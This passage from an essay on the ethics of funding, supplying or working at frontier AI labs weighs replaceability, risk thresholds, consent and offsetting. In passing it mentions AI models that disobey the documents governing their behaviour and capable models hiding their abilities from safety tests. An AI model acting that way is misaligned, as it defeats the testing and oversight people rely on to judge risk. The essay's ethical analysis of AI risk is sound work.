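- Ordinary benefits may outweigh the reason too easily. Polkamp accepts that Tom may shovel waste to save his own life, but if his chance of being in the set is small, much lesser benefits might be enough.
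- It is unclear why being in the set is wrong at all. A group can act wrongly without each member doing so. Tom might at least make Robinson drown a few minutes sooner, but in a case like climate change, one person's drive may make countless people only imperceptibly thirstier.

Barry concedes that a group's wrongdoing doesn't automatically make each member a wrongdoer. But he thinks that unless each person who poisoned Sally acted wrongly, we can't explain why each owes her compensation, or why others may use more force against each of them to save her than they may use against innocent bystanders.

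The argument from compensation doesn't show that Susan acted wrongly, because Barry allows that she might be justified in dumping waste to keep her job and still owe Sally something. Owing compensation shows only that she had a moral reason not to dump it. The argument from force is weak for a different reason. Stopping one polluter does Sally no good if nine others carry on, so force makes sense only as part of an effort to stop enough of them. Someone who could join such an effort has a clearer reason to hold back than someone who would be refusing alone.

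Polkamp's difficulties are more serious for some contributors to AI than for others. Her third difficulty is real for a saver whose pension fund owns a tiny stake in a lab. It has little force for a cloud company with a contract worth more than $100 billion, or for a researcher who leads a training run, because neither contribution is anything like the effect of one drive on the climate. The second difficulty also weakens when the possible harm is human extinction, because Barry and Øverland's reason gets stronger as the outcome gets worse. It is also not very worrying that someone who is certain to be outside the set escapes the duty, because she has not helped to harm anyone, though she may still have other reasons not to associate with the lab.

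### An investor and a researcher who refuse

Two examples with invented figures show how much difference a refusal can make. In the first, a lab wants to sell $10 billion of new shares and investors offer $25 billion. An investor to whom the lab has promised $500 million of shares withdraws. The lab offers her shares to another investor and still raises $10 billion. It would raise less only if more than thirty investors of her size withdrew.

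Her withdrawal can still have an effect elsewhere, because the substitute would otherwise have used the money for something else. Suppose that $400 million would have gone into government bonds and $100 million into a second frontier lab, which can't find another backer. Frontier labs then receive $100 million less in total, provided that the first investor doesn't put her own money into one of them. She may also be wrong that other investors are waiting to take her place. If she thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the lab will miss its funding target even with her money, in which case nobody would replace her $500 million, withdrawing reduces the lab's expected funding by $10 million.

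In the second example, Lab A offers a job to Anna, who would add ten days' progress to its work each year. If she refuses, it will hire Ben, who would add nine. On MacAskill's subtraction, her refusal costs the lab one day. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, calls this the Simple Analysis and objects that it ignores what he calls the Iteration Effect, in which one replacement leads to another. Ben has to leave a job at Lab B, which then needs a replacement for him, and so on:

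| Employer | If Anna accepts | If Anna refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Anna, 10 days | Ben, 9 days |
| Lab B | Ben, 9 days | Clara, 8 days |
| Lab C | Clara, 8 days | Dev, 7 days, hired from outside frontier AI |
| Total | 27 days | 24 days |

Anna's refusal reduces progress across the three labs by three days, the difference between what she would have added and what Dev adds. If Lab C can't replace Clara, the total falls to 17 days, and the loss is the full ten days Anna would have contributed. These totals assume that each person is equally productive in any of the jobs and that Anna leaves frontier AI. If she joins a fourth lab instead, her refusal might not slow the field at all.

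If Anna accepts, her part in what Lab A builds depends on what she does there, and none of these sums measures that. If the lab's model kills people, she can't reduce her part to a tenth by pointing out that Ben would have done nine-tenths of the work. MacAskill's subtraction is a way of valuing her choice between two futures. Both that value and her part in the work matter to whether she should accept. If her salary would save lives, it is relevant that refusing would slow the labs by only three days, just as it is relevant to Susan that Sally will die anyway. If Anna merely wants the salary, she still has to justify ten days' work on a dangerous model, even if refusing would achieve very little.

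### How scarce researchers, money and chips are

Contributors rarely know that someone else would take their place. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out that an employer who says "If you don't do it, someone else will" is logically committed to claiming that you will do the job if everyone else refuses. Hardly anyone would accept that claim from an employer who wanted a nuclear bomb. The employer can truthfully say only that someone else might do it. The *Primer* adds that a refusal by mathematicians can have a much bigger impact than one in most other fields. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill and Todd co-founded, popularised the idea of replaceability but later corrected its advice. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable, and that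 nobody should be confident of having little impact without a much more detailed analysis.

Recruiters describe the leading AI researchers as very scarce. One headhunter puts the number of people in China who can lead large-scale pretraining at about 200, according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese account of the competition for AI staff. The head of recruiting at Cursor, which makes programming tools, described his approach as finding the 50 people in the world who can do a particular job well (reported in IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了*, 2026). These are rough estimates by people whose business is finding rare talent, and they concern the very top of the field, so they are little evidence about the many researchers who work under the leaders of a training run.

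Very high pay is also weaker evidence than it seems of how much a researcher speeds up the whole field. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a commentary on AI salaries, argues that companies base their top offers on what they would lose if a rival hired the person. If so, an enormous salary shows only that a researcher matters to the competition between labs.

Labs seem able to fill most vacancies. 宁 reports that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, while Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 percent. These headcounts don't measure how good the replacements were. Many of those who leave continue the same work elsewhere. Nearly 70 specialists left Seed, the ByteDance team that builds its foundation models, over the past year, and roughly 30 of them went to Tencent (ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026)).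 They take what they know with them, such as how to mix training data and which methods have already failed. A researcher who resigns may therefore speed up the field by joining a rival, and is more likely to slow it by moving to another industry.

A resignation can also influence other people. If only a few hundred people can do a job, someone who refuses it may know many of the others and could persuade some of them to refuse too. Coxon's posts reached a very large audience, so the effect of his departure doesn't depend only on how good his replacement at Anthropic is. Nobody has measured how many researchers reconsidered their jobs because he left.

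Money looks easier to replace, at least for popular companies. 虎嗅's *FA眼中的AI人才战* (2026) reports that a sought-after Chinese AI project pitched to more than 2,000 investors at one event, and that founders in popular fields now choose among their backers. Losing one investor would make no difference to such a company. But start-ups need far less money than frontier labs. According to 宁, the four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, and Amazon's capital spending was about to exceed the cash its business brings in. Few other firms could replace funding on that scale. A fund with $10 million to invest is therefore probably much easier to replace than a cloud company with $10 billion, though even $10 billion would matter little in the short run to a lab with a reserve the size of Anthropic's.

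The evidence is thinnest for chips. Rijo linked Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss to $5 billion of short-term compute, which suggests it could not quickly get enough on better terms. Anthropic also buys from several large suppliers, which should make it less dependent on any one. Neither fact shows how long it would have to wait for replacement compute if, say, Google withdrew, or how much its other suppliers could add in the meantime.

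Even when chips are scarce, a supplier's refusal does not necessarily reduce the total compute available to frontier labs. If every available chip has a buyer, a cloud company that turns Anthropic away can rent the same machines to another frontier lab. Anthropic would then have less compute, but frontier labs as a whole would have just as much. To reduce the total, the company would have to use the machines for something else or build fewer data centres.

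## How a duty not to harm applies to a small chance of catastrophe

Even a contributor whom nobody could replace may add very little to the chance of catastrophe, and the catastrophe may never happen. Philosophers usually state the duty not to harm for cases in which the harm is certain. Unruh describes a version of Push in which the boulder may roll down one slope and crush a person, or down another, empty slope. Unruh holds that pushing this boulder is harder to justify than failing to stop a rolling boulder that is just as likely to crush someone. That seems right whatever the probability, but it leaves open how quickly the reason against pushing weakens as the probability falls. If that reason weakens fast enough, a strict duty not to harm might require almost nothing of someone who adds one in a million to the risk of extinction.

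Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that nearly every act has some chance of breaking a given moral rule, and that almost no act is certain to break it. A duty that forbids any chance of killing an innocent person would therefore forbid even driving a friend to the airport, while a duty that forbids only acts that are certain to kill one would hardly ever apply. Both rules clearly fail, and the three main alternatives are to multiply the harm by its probability, to forbid only risks above some threshold, or to ask whether the risk is fair to each person exposed to it.

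### Multiplying harm by its probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes how someone who believes in strict duties could multiply the badness of a harm by its probability. Suppose you may kill an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 others. We can then count a killing as 1,000 times as bad as a death you fail to prevent. A 1 percent chance of killing someone counts for a hundredth as much, so saving ten people would justify taking that chance. The duty is still strict, but driving to the airport needs only a modest justification because the chance of killing someone on the way is so small.

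Suppose that a contributor adds one in a million to the probability that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. Each person's risk rises by only one in a million, but across 8 billion people that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If each of these deaths counts 1,000 times as much as a life saved, she must expect to save 8 million lives to justify her contribution. If she only enables the harm, and each death she enables counts 100 times as much as a life saved, she must still expect to save 800,000.

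Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates the same 8,000 deaths for the release of a single AI model, and calls this "an awful lot of corpses". But he doesn't think the figure alone shows that the release would be wrong. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss reminds him of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should make us believe in God, and decision theorists still disagree about such reasoning. The results also depend heavily on whom we count. If we include the 10 quadrillion future people who could live on Earth by one of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimates, the same one-in-a-million risk gives 10 billion expected deaths. With some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which allow for settling other galaxies, even a probability of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> gives trillions. Häggström thinks that crossing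 a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, so anyone who took these calculations literally would have to avoid even ordinary activities.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, objects to multiplying the seriousness of a wrong by its probability, even when the numbers are ordinary. Multiplying makes sense for someone who wants to bring about as much of some value as possible, like an investor comparing expected returns. But a person who refuses to lie because lying is disrespectful isn't trying to minimise disrespect in the world, and her view doesn't imply that a 10 percent chance of telling a lie is a tenth as disrespectful as lying. Tenenbaum also imagines that you may not shoot at an attacker because a bystander is running towards the line of fire. If you aim a millimetre to one side, you are very slightly less likely to hit her. It seems implausible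 that so small a change could make the shot permissible, but if permissibility depends on multiplying, at some point it must.

As an alternative to multiplying a harm by its probability, Tenenbaum proposes that risk changes what kind of act someone performs. Killing a person, endangering her and exposing her to a trivial risk are different acts governed by different rules. You may endanger someone's life only for a very significant good, such as stopping a murderer, but you may impose a trivial risk for a small good. Probability alone doesn't determine which rule applies. A bad driver who is an even worse shot might be more likely to kill you by giving you a lift than by firing a few shots at you from ten metres away, but only the shots count as endangering you.

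It is hard to say which of these our contributor does. The added risk to each person is trivial, but "endangering" seems the right word for making human extinction more likely. Tenenbaum's examples, mostly everyday ones such as driving and white-water rafting, don't settle this.

Tenenbaum uses an example to explain why higher stakes matter. A man who knows his llama doesn't spit charges children to pet it. He then learns that one girl is so allergic to llama saliva that contact with it would leave her in agony for life. His evidence about the llama hasn't changed, but Tenenbaum suggests that he may no longer count as knowing that it won't spit, and so should not let her pet it. Likewise, a chip maker that says it knows its products won't hurt anyone may no longer be entitled to say so when the possible harm is extinction. It would then have to find out more before selling, or accept that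 the sale imposes a risk and justify imposing it.

### Setting a threshold

A threshold is a maximum acceptable probability of killing an innocent person. An act that exceeds it is wrong whatever good it would do, but large enough benefits can justify an act that falls below it. Any particular threshold looks arbitrary, since it is hard to say why the limit should be 0.1 percent and not 0.2 percent.

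Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a more serious problem. Two skiers are heading down separate slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You may kill a skier who is trying to commit murder but not one who has no idea of the danger, and you aren't sure which each skier is. Suppose the threshold for an acceptable risk of killing an innocent person is 10 percent, and each skier has a 6 percent chance of being innocent. Each shot is permitted on its own, but shooting both is not, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 11.64 percent. Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle, that if each of two acts is permitted whether or not you do the other, you may do both.

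Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that duties of this kind protect individuals. Each skier has a right not to be killed if he is innocent, but the two together are not a third person with a right of their own. We should therefore apply the threshold to each person's risk separately, which means you may shoot both.

Tenenbaum's counterexample to this is a virus that will escape from your car if you drive to buy running shoes. It will spread around the world until it reaches the one person who is not immune at that moment, and kill that person. Each person's risk is about 1 in 7 billion, far below any sensible threshold, but surely you may not drive to the shop, because someone is almost certain to die.

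Extinction differs from the virus because everyone would die together, so the chance that our contributor kills anyone is the same as each person's own risk, one in a million. A threshold therefore treats her the same way whichever of the two it limits. But suppose that someone else picks 8,000 people at random from the whole world and kills them. In both cases, each person's risk beforehand is one in a million and the expected number of deaths is 8,000. A limit on the chance of killing anyone forbids the draw but may permit the contribution, which will probably kill nobody. A limit on each person's risk treats the two alike and may permit both, which is absurd. Neither limit accounts for the 8 billion people our contributor would kill if the catastrophe happened.

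The threshold for acceptable risk could be lower for worse harms, but it would also have to limit the risk someone adds rather than the total risk. Unruh illustrates this with a driver who speeds up near a pedestrian on a slippery road. If the pedestrian's risk was already above the threshold, a limit on her total risk can't explain why it is wrong to increase it. If some insiders are right that AI has a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone, then our risk, like the pedestrian's, is already above the threshold.

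### Dividing the risk among a thousand contributors

Suppose that nobody may add more than one in ten million to the risk of extinction. Our contributor adds one in a million, so she may not contribute. But this limit would allow a thousand contributors to add one in a billion each, although together they would add the same risk as she does.

| Approach | One contributor adds one in a million | Each of a thousand contributors adds one in a billion |
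|---|---|---|
| Multiplying, with each killing counted 1,000 times | Forbidden unless she expects to save 8 million lives | Forbidden unless each expects to save 8,000 lives |
| Threshold of one in 100,000 | Permitted if the benefits are large enough | Permitted if the benefits are large enough |
| Threshold of one in ten million | Forbidden whatever the benefits | Permitted if the benefits are large enough |
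| Tenenbaum's kinds of act | Depends on whether she endangers people | Depends also on whether their acts belong together |
| Fairness to each person exposed | Forbidden unless the risk is part of a fair arrangement that benefits everyone exposed | The same |

Multiplication works when the risk is divided among a thousand contributors, because the lives they must expect to save still add up to 8 million. The division is a problem for a threshold applied to each contribution, because a lab could sell small enough shares to raise any amount of money without any investor doing wrong. Aboodi and colleagues' reply doesn't help, because it works when separate acts threaten separate people, and here every contributor threatens the same 8 billion. Huemer had already raised this difficulty for repeated risks to one person.

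Tenenbaum thinks we sometimes have to judge a series of acts as a whole. An employee brings his dog to work, where one colleague has an allergy that would be dangerous only if she were stuck in a lift with the dog. The chance of this is tiny, so he is allowed to bring the dog. Then he becomes the lift operator and rides with the dog all day. Each trip is as safe as before, but it would be wrong for him to make all of them. By the same reasoning, an investor who buys shares in every funding round, or a cloud company that signs one contract after another, can't assess each transaction as though it were the only one.

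But the lift operator makes every trip himself, whereas no investor makes all thousand contributions. People who share a lab's project can more reasonably treat what they do together as one act than investors who have never met can. Investors who act separately can still be responsible, though. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry holds each of the ten people who poisoned the river responsible even if they acted without any coordination. It seems best to apply any threshold to the whole project, and to let the size of a person's share affect how much she must give up to avoid contributing. A small investor who can easily put her money elsewhere then has little excuse for helping to fund a project that exceeds the threshold.

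### Not knowing whether one has contributed

These figures are much more precise than anything a real contributor could know. A researcher may not even know whether the lab still uses her code. Barry (2005), in *Applying the contribution principle*, discusses this kind of uncertainty in connection with global poverty. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is so bad, but Barry thinks that in ethics we should err in favour of the people who are suffering. In his view, even people who only suspect that they have contributed substantially to severe deprivation should try to do something about it. In *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty*, he adds that affluent people who are unsure of their part have good reason to risk paying too much compensation rather than too little.

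Unruh's version of the poisoned teapot supports Barry. A woman isn't sure whether she put arsenic or sugar in a pot of tea that five people are about to drink. She can either pour it away or save five strangers who have certainly swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks the woman may pour the tea away even if she is only 75 percent sure it contains poison. On average that saves 3.75 people instead of five, so the number of lives and her possible responsibility for the poisoning both seem to matter.

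But Barry's principle is less suited to AI than to poverty. If an affluent person pays compensation she doesn't owe, the money still helps someone poor. If a researcher quits because she wrongly suspects that her work is dangerous, her quitting may make nobody safer. Barry is also writing about people who already suffer deprivation, whereas an AI catastrophe so far has only possible victims. His principle therefore gives a former researcher good reason to warn people or help reduce the danger, even if she can't prove that the lab used her work. It gives less guidance to someone who is deciding whether to join a lab and hasn't yet contributed anything.

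### Fairness, tolerable risk and consent

Multiplying a harm by its probability and setting a threshold both leave out who gains from a risk and who bears it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks you may expose a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Driving arguably meets this condition, since most of us both impose the risk and benefit from the roads. Frontier AI is much less likely to meet it at present, because shareholders and staff stand to gain far more than most people, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill those who never use AI.

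The main difficulty in judging risks by their fairness is deciding whether to judge them before or after the outcome is known. Before any accident, each of us can welcome a rule that lets people drive. After one, it is hard to justify that rule to a dying pedestrian by pointing out how much time it saved other people. Similarly, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction might be acceptable beforehand in return for better medicine, but nobody could justify it to the victims afterwards. Fairness may therefore permit us to contribute to such a risk if we judge it beforehand, but forbids it if we judge it afterwards.

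Häggström approaches the same problem through consent. In Häggström's example, you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in August 2025 had yet to decide whether to release GPT-5. One difference is that the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people who would be put at risk.

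Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction from AI development that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström doesn't give a figure for his, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because 35 releases that each carried an independent 2 percent risk would more likely than not lead to human extinction. He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that they can't show this with their tests, partly because a capable model might hide what it can do.

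Häggström recognises that the kind of consent doctors seek from patients would not work here, because giving everyone a veto would stop any large project, and without a veto people can't opt out. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He concludes that the companies act impermissibly, and that "someone else will do it" explains their conduct but doesn't excuse it. One problem with his proposal is that the leading labs he discusses are American but the risk is worldwide, and an American election could not give consent on behalf of people in Kenya or Peru.

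Häggström's argument about consent applies to suppliers more readily than his argument about tolerable risk. Suppose a mechanic fits the taxi with a more powerful engine, knowing that the driver wants it for the jump and that his passengers have refused. She can't defend herself by saying that it was the driver's job to get their permission, because she too is putting them in danger without it. The same objection doesn't apply to a mechanic who only changed the taxi's oil last month. A cloud company is in a similar position to the first mechanic if it knows what a lab is building and knows that the public has not agreed to it.

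The argument about tolerable risk depends on how much each supplier adds. If the total risk from AI is 10 percent, a contributor who adds a one-in-a-million risk accounts for only a hundred-thousandth of the total. Her part alone can be tolerable even if the whole enterprise is not. A cloud company that accounts for a hundredth of the total can hardly call its part trivial, since it adds 0.1 percent, or 8 million expected deaths.

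### Whether benefits can replace consent

Suppliers might answer that AI will benefit the people it endangers. It may cure diseases, and people accept small risks of death for much less, such as cycling to a shop to save half an hour. A doctor can operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would probably agree if he could. Perhaps a supplier can similarly assume that most people would accept a small risk from AI in return for what they might gain.

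But the doctor relies on what the patient would probably say because she can't ask him. Governments can ask the public about AI, and Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow the race to superintelligence. A supplier who assumes that people would agree is ignoring evidence that they don't. The benefits still count in favour of her contribution and may answer a complaint that the risk is unfair, but they don't show that anyone has agreed to that risk.

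The same gamble can also be good for one person and bad for another. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a one-in-a-million risk of extinction for a better chance of a cure, while a healthy twenty-year-old might refuse. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when we know a person's attitude to risk, we should use it to judge how a decision affects them. Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more cautious on another person's behalf than they would be themselves. On either view, an investor who enjoys a gamble should not assume that everyone else does.

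## Whether safety benefits can justify a contribution

Some people who contribute to frontier labs think their contributions make everyone safer on balance. Joe Carlsmith set out a detailed argument of this kind in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic. He accepts most of what the labs' critics believe about the danger, so his argument doesn't depend on playing it down.

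### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic could cause the catastrophe or play an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. In his view, no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person. He also doesn't think any lab has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find, and it amounts to getting lucky or getting less advanced AIs to solve the problem in time. He doesn't believe that better medicine or economic growth currently justifies the risk. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is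 that someone else may build it anyway.

He would like governments and companies to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence until we understand much better how to do it safely. Without such an agreement, he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own, since some of its rivals would carry on. But he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race.

Carlsmith judges that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A company at the frontier is unusually well placed to do safety research on the most advanced models and publish the results, show that models can behave dangerously, set standards for the industry and support regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that the benefits outweigh its part in speeding up AI and intensifying the race. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that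 this comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and he is wary of arguments that rely on the company doing good things that would severely damage its business.

Carlsmith would not treat a finding that Anthropic does more harm than good as decisive. Someone who joins a harmful organisation generally strengthens whatever it does, but one person's work there can still do more good than harm. He separates whether such work has good results from whether it is permissible. On the second question, he relies on a fairly strong intuition, rather than an argument, that some people he knows are right to work at AI companies. He names Hubinger and Ethan Perez, another safety researcher at Anthropic. If that intuition is reliable, showing that Anthropic does more harm than good isn't enough to show that nobody should work there.

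The inference is sound, but the intuition covers very few people, and pretraining researchers, investors and cloud companies are not among them. Because Carlsmith knows the people he has in mind, it is hard to tell whether he is judging their actions or their character. Someone who doesn't know them might start from the opposite intuition, that it is wrong for anyone to help a company with a serious chance of killing everyone. If Carlsmith's own objection about Wilfred succeeds, good results could justify working at a lab much more easily, but he doesn't claim the objection is decisive.

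He joined Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how its AI model, Claude, should behave. But he acknowledges that much of the danger may come from AIs that disobey such documents, in which case a better document would reduce the danger only slightly.

### How much depends on the role

An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities (making the models more powerful) argued in an online discussion that this work reduces the risk of catastrophe on balance. The employee put the chance that it is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at about 25 percent, and thought that capabilities work at other labs was probably quite bad for the world. This position is bolder than Carlsmith's. Hubinger's research might reduce the danger even if Anthropic as a whole increases it, but work that simply makes Anthropic's models more powerful can reduce the danger only if Anthropic's success does.

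80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) draws the same distinction. It recommends considering jobs in safety research, some kinds of governance work, the design of policies for releasing models safely, and security against model theft, because people in these jobs can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall. Most other jobs, including research on more powerful models, sales, marketing, fundraising, human resources and operations, mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI progress. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding these jobs unless you trust the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good".

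According to 80,000 Hours, scaling up models probably speeds progress more than fine-tuning existing ones, and slower research now might mean faster and more dangerous progress later if chips keep accumulating. Some people also take a slightly harmful job early on to learn things that will help them do more good later. One adviser defended this by pointing out that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth to the field. The adviser added that this argument doesn't work for large labs or funders. 80,000 Hours is wary of it even for individuals, because people could use it to justify unethical actions.

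This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether an employee is justified in working on capabilities. It allows someone who trusts Anthropic enough to take almost any job there, and the people who trust the company most are often its own employees. 80,000 Hours warns applicants that labs select staff who believe in the company's decisions.

### The case against working inside a lab

Safety research can also help a lab build and sell more powerful models. Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also make them easier to turn into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas for building them. A safety team also makes the lab look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. The lab's managers can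 move safety researchers to other work when competition gets tougher, and anyone who refuses may lose their job. Ellen also thinks the models become more complex faster than anyone can find general ways to contain them.

If this is right, a safety researcher who counts only the failures she catches leaves out the extra customers who trust the product because she is there and the engineers who joined because the company seemed careful. One commenter replied to Ellen that a lab without safety-minded staff would do the same public relations with less concern for safety behind it. That may be true of one person's choice, but Ellen is also thinking about what a whole community does. If organisations like 80,000 Hours stopped recommending jobs at labs, many people would learn at once that the work was controversial, and the labs would lose an endorsement that no single resignation can remove.

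Other critics say that people have tried for about a decade to influence AI companies from the inside, and have failed. They would rather make working at a lab shameful, and think this is impossible while people who fear AI keep taking jobs there. Events at OpenAI support these critics. According to 80,000 Hours, the company's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in 2023, but he regained control after employees threatened to leave, and then replaced the board. In 2024 several senior safety staff resigned, reportedly because their team had not received the 20 percent of OpenAI's compute that the company had publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

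Inside influence has had successes too. Anthropic's 2023 policy of applying stricter precautions to more dangerous models seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that current OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities won clarifications and commitments from it. But policies and commitments are much smaller sacrifices for a company than dropping out of the race, which Carlsmith thinks may one day be the right thing for Anthropic to do. There is no evidence yet that inside influence works when a lab has most to lose.

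The critics' last argument concerns how people at labs reason about risk. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many of them are utilitarians, or nearly so, and give no special weight to human beings. If AIs could be conscious and far happier than people, a utilitarian might accept a risk of human extinction to fill the universe with such AIs. The article cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. It concedes that the influential people it names may not endorse extinction.

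The evidence about those people is poor, since much of it consists of friendships, marriages and shared houses. One of them, Amanda Askell, leads a team at Anthropic that works on its models' personality. Before she had that job, she co-wrote a paper arguing that good done to some people usually can't make up for harm done to others, a view that a reckless utilitarian is unlikely to hold. Carlsmith doesn't fit that description either, because he thinks the direct benefits of AI don't justify the risk.

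The same worry arises without blissful AIs. Suppose someone cares only about people alive today and hopes that AI will cure ageing. Nearly 1 percent of those people die each year anyway, so she might accept a 1 percent risk of extinction to get AI a year sooner. Anyone who took that gamble every year for a century would more likely than not kill everyone. People who reason this way can be attracted to a gamble that those who bear the risk have never accepted and might well refuse.

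### Weighing the risk added against the risk removed

Suppose that a contributor adds a risk *h* of catastrophe and removes a risk *b*. Let *k* be the number of times more that harm of the kind she risks counts than harm she prevents. Her contribution can then pass only if

*b* > *kh*.

*b* includes only the risk a contribution removes, so it excludes other benefits like cosmic bliss and cheaper accounting software. A contribution that passes this test might still be wrong for other reasons, such as exceeding a threshold for acceptable risk.

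Suppose a researcher adds 2 in a million to the risk of extinction and removes 5 in a million. The figures are invented, since nobody can measure either quantity so precisely. Among 8 billion people, she adds 16,000 expected deaths and prevents 40,000. Her work passes only if *k* is below 2.5, the ratio of deaths prevented to deaths added.

| Value of *k* | Risk she must remove to justify adding 2 in a million | Is removing 5 in a million enough? |
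|---|---|---|
| 1, as for a consequentialist | More than 2 in a million | Yes |
| 2 | More than 4 in a million | Yes |
| 3 | More than 6 in a million | No |
| 100 | More than 200 in a million | No |
| 1,000 | More than 2,000 in a million | No |

The verdict depends partly on whether the researcher does harm or merely enables it. If she does harm and each killing counts as much as 1,000 deaths she could have prevented, she must reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points. Where the total risk is 10 percent, that is a fiftieth of it, which very few people could hope to remove. If she merely enables harm, *k* should be lower, and on Barry and Øverland's view it may be close to 1 when an enabler acts to reduce the total harm. An investor with the same figures might therefore meet the test even if the researcher does not. This is awkward, because the investor has less control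 over what the lab does and so less reason to be confident about *b*.

The test also helps to explain the advice about roles, because it depends on the ratio of *b* to *h* rather than the size of either. Someone who secures a lab's models against theft might reduce risk by 2 in a million and add only 0.1 in a million, so she would pass for any *k* below 20. She removes less risk than the first researcher but can justify her work much more easily. A researcher who scales up models adds far more risk, so even a large benefit may leave her with a ratio close to 1.

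The same reasoning applies to the capabilities employee's estimate. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that the work removes a risk *b* and a 25 percent chance that it is a mistake and adds a risk *h*. The work then passes only if 0.75*b* > *k* × 0.25*h*. If *b* and *h* are equally large, *k* must be below 3. If the mistake would add three times the risk that success would remove, the work fails even when *k* is 1. We therefore learn little from "about 25 percent" until we know how bad the mistake would be, and the employee described it as immensely harmful.

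Small errors in the estimates can also change the result. If the first researcher removes 3 in a million rather than 5, she passes only if *k* is below 1.5. The people who estimate *b* and *h* often have salaries, shares and friendships that depend on the answer.

### Unruh's analysis of offsetting

The test treats the risk a contributor adds and the risk she removes as separate. But if her safety work cancels the risk she adds before it threatens anyone, perhaps there is no harm for *k* to multiply. Barry and Cullity (2021) argue that when one action imposes an excessive risk and another reduces risk by the same amount, doing both is sometimes permissible.

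Unruh compares two people who offset risks. Clara has an app that tracks the risk her actions impose on others. When she drives home after a night of drinking, the app offsets the danger by buying more fair-trade products or giving to charity on her behalf. Anna owns a factory and releases extra toxic waste into a river, but filters out the same amount at the same time. Clara still puts a pedestrian in more danger, whereas Anna doesn't change the risk to anyone along the river. Unruh holds that the constraint against doing harm counts against what Clara does but not what Anna does.

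Simple versions of the constraint can't explain this. If it required us to minimise the harm we do over our whole lives, Clara could drive drunk as long as the app balanced her total. If it required only that we avoid risking harm in the choice we face now, it would count against Anna's decision to release the waste, whatever she filtered out. Unruh proposes instead that each of us has a reason not to do anything that makes us more likely to do a particular harm to a particular person. Anna would have this reason if she filtered the water on only one side of the river, because people on the other side would be in more danger. She would also have it if she left the waste in the water and reduced air pollution by enough to keep each resident's overall risk the same, because a person's lower risk from the air doesn't cancel their higher risk from the water.

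In a third example, whether the constraint applies may depend on how an antidote works. Someone has poisoned a man's coffee, giving him a 50 percent chance of heart damage. His wife adds more poison, which raises the chance to 70 percent, and then an antidote that brings it back to 50. If the antidote neutralises the poison, Unruh thinks the constraint doesn't apply. If it protects the heart through a separate biological process, the wife seems to harm him in one way and benefit him in another. Unruh is unsure about this version but leans towards thinking the constraint applies.

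Safety work that goes into the same model as a researcher's capabilities work is most like Anna's filter. If a training method makes a model both more powerful and less likely to turn on people, we should assess the danger from the finished model and not count its extra power as a separate harm. Research published to make other labs' models safer is more like cleaning the air. It reduces the danger people face, but it doesn't cancel the danger from the model built by the researcher's own lab.

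### When everyone becomes safer

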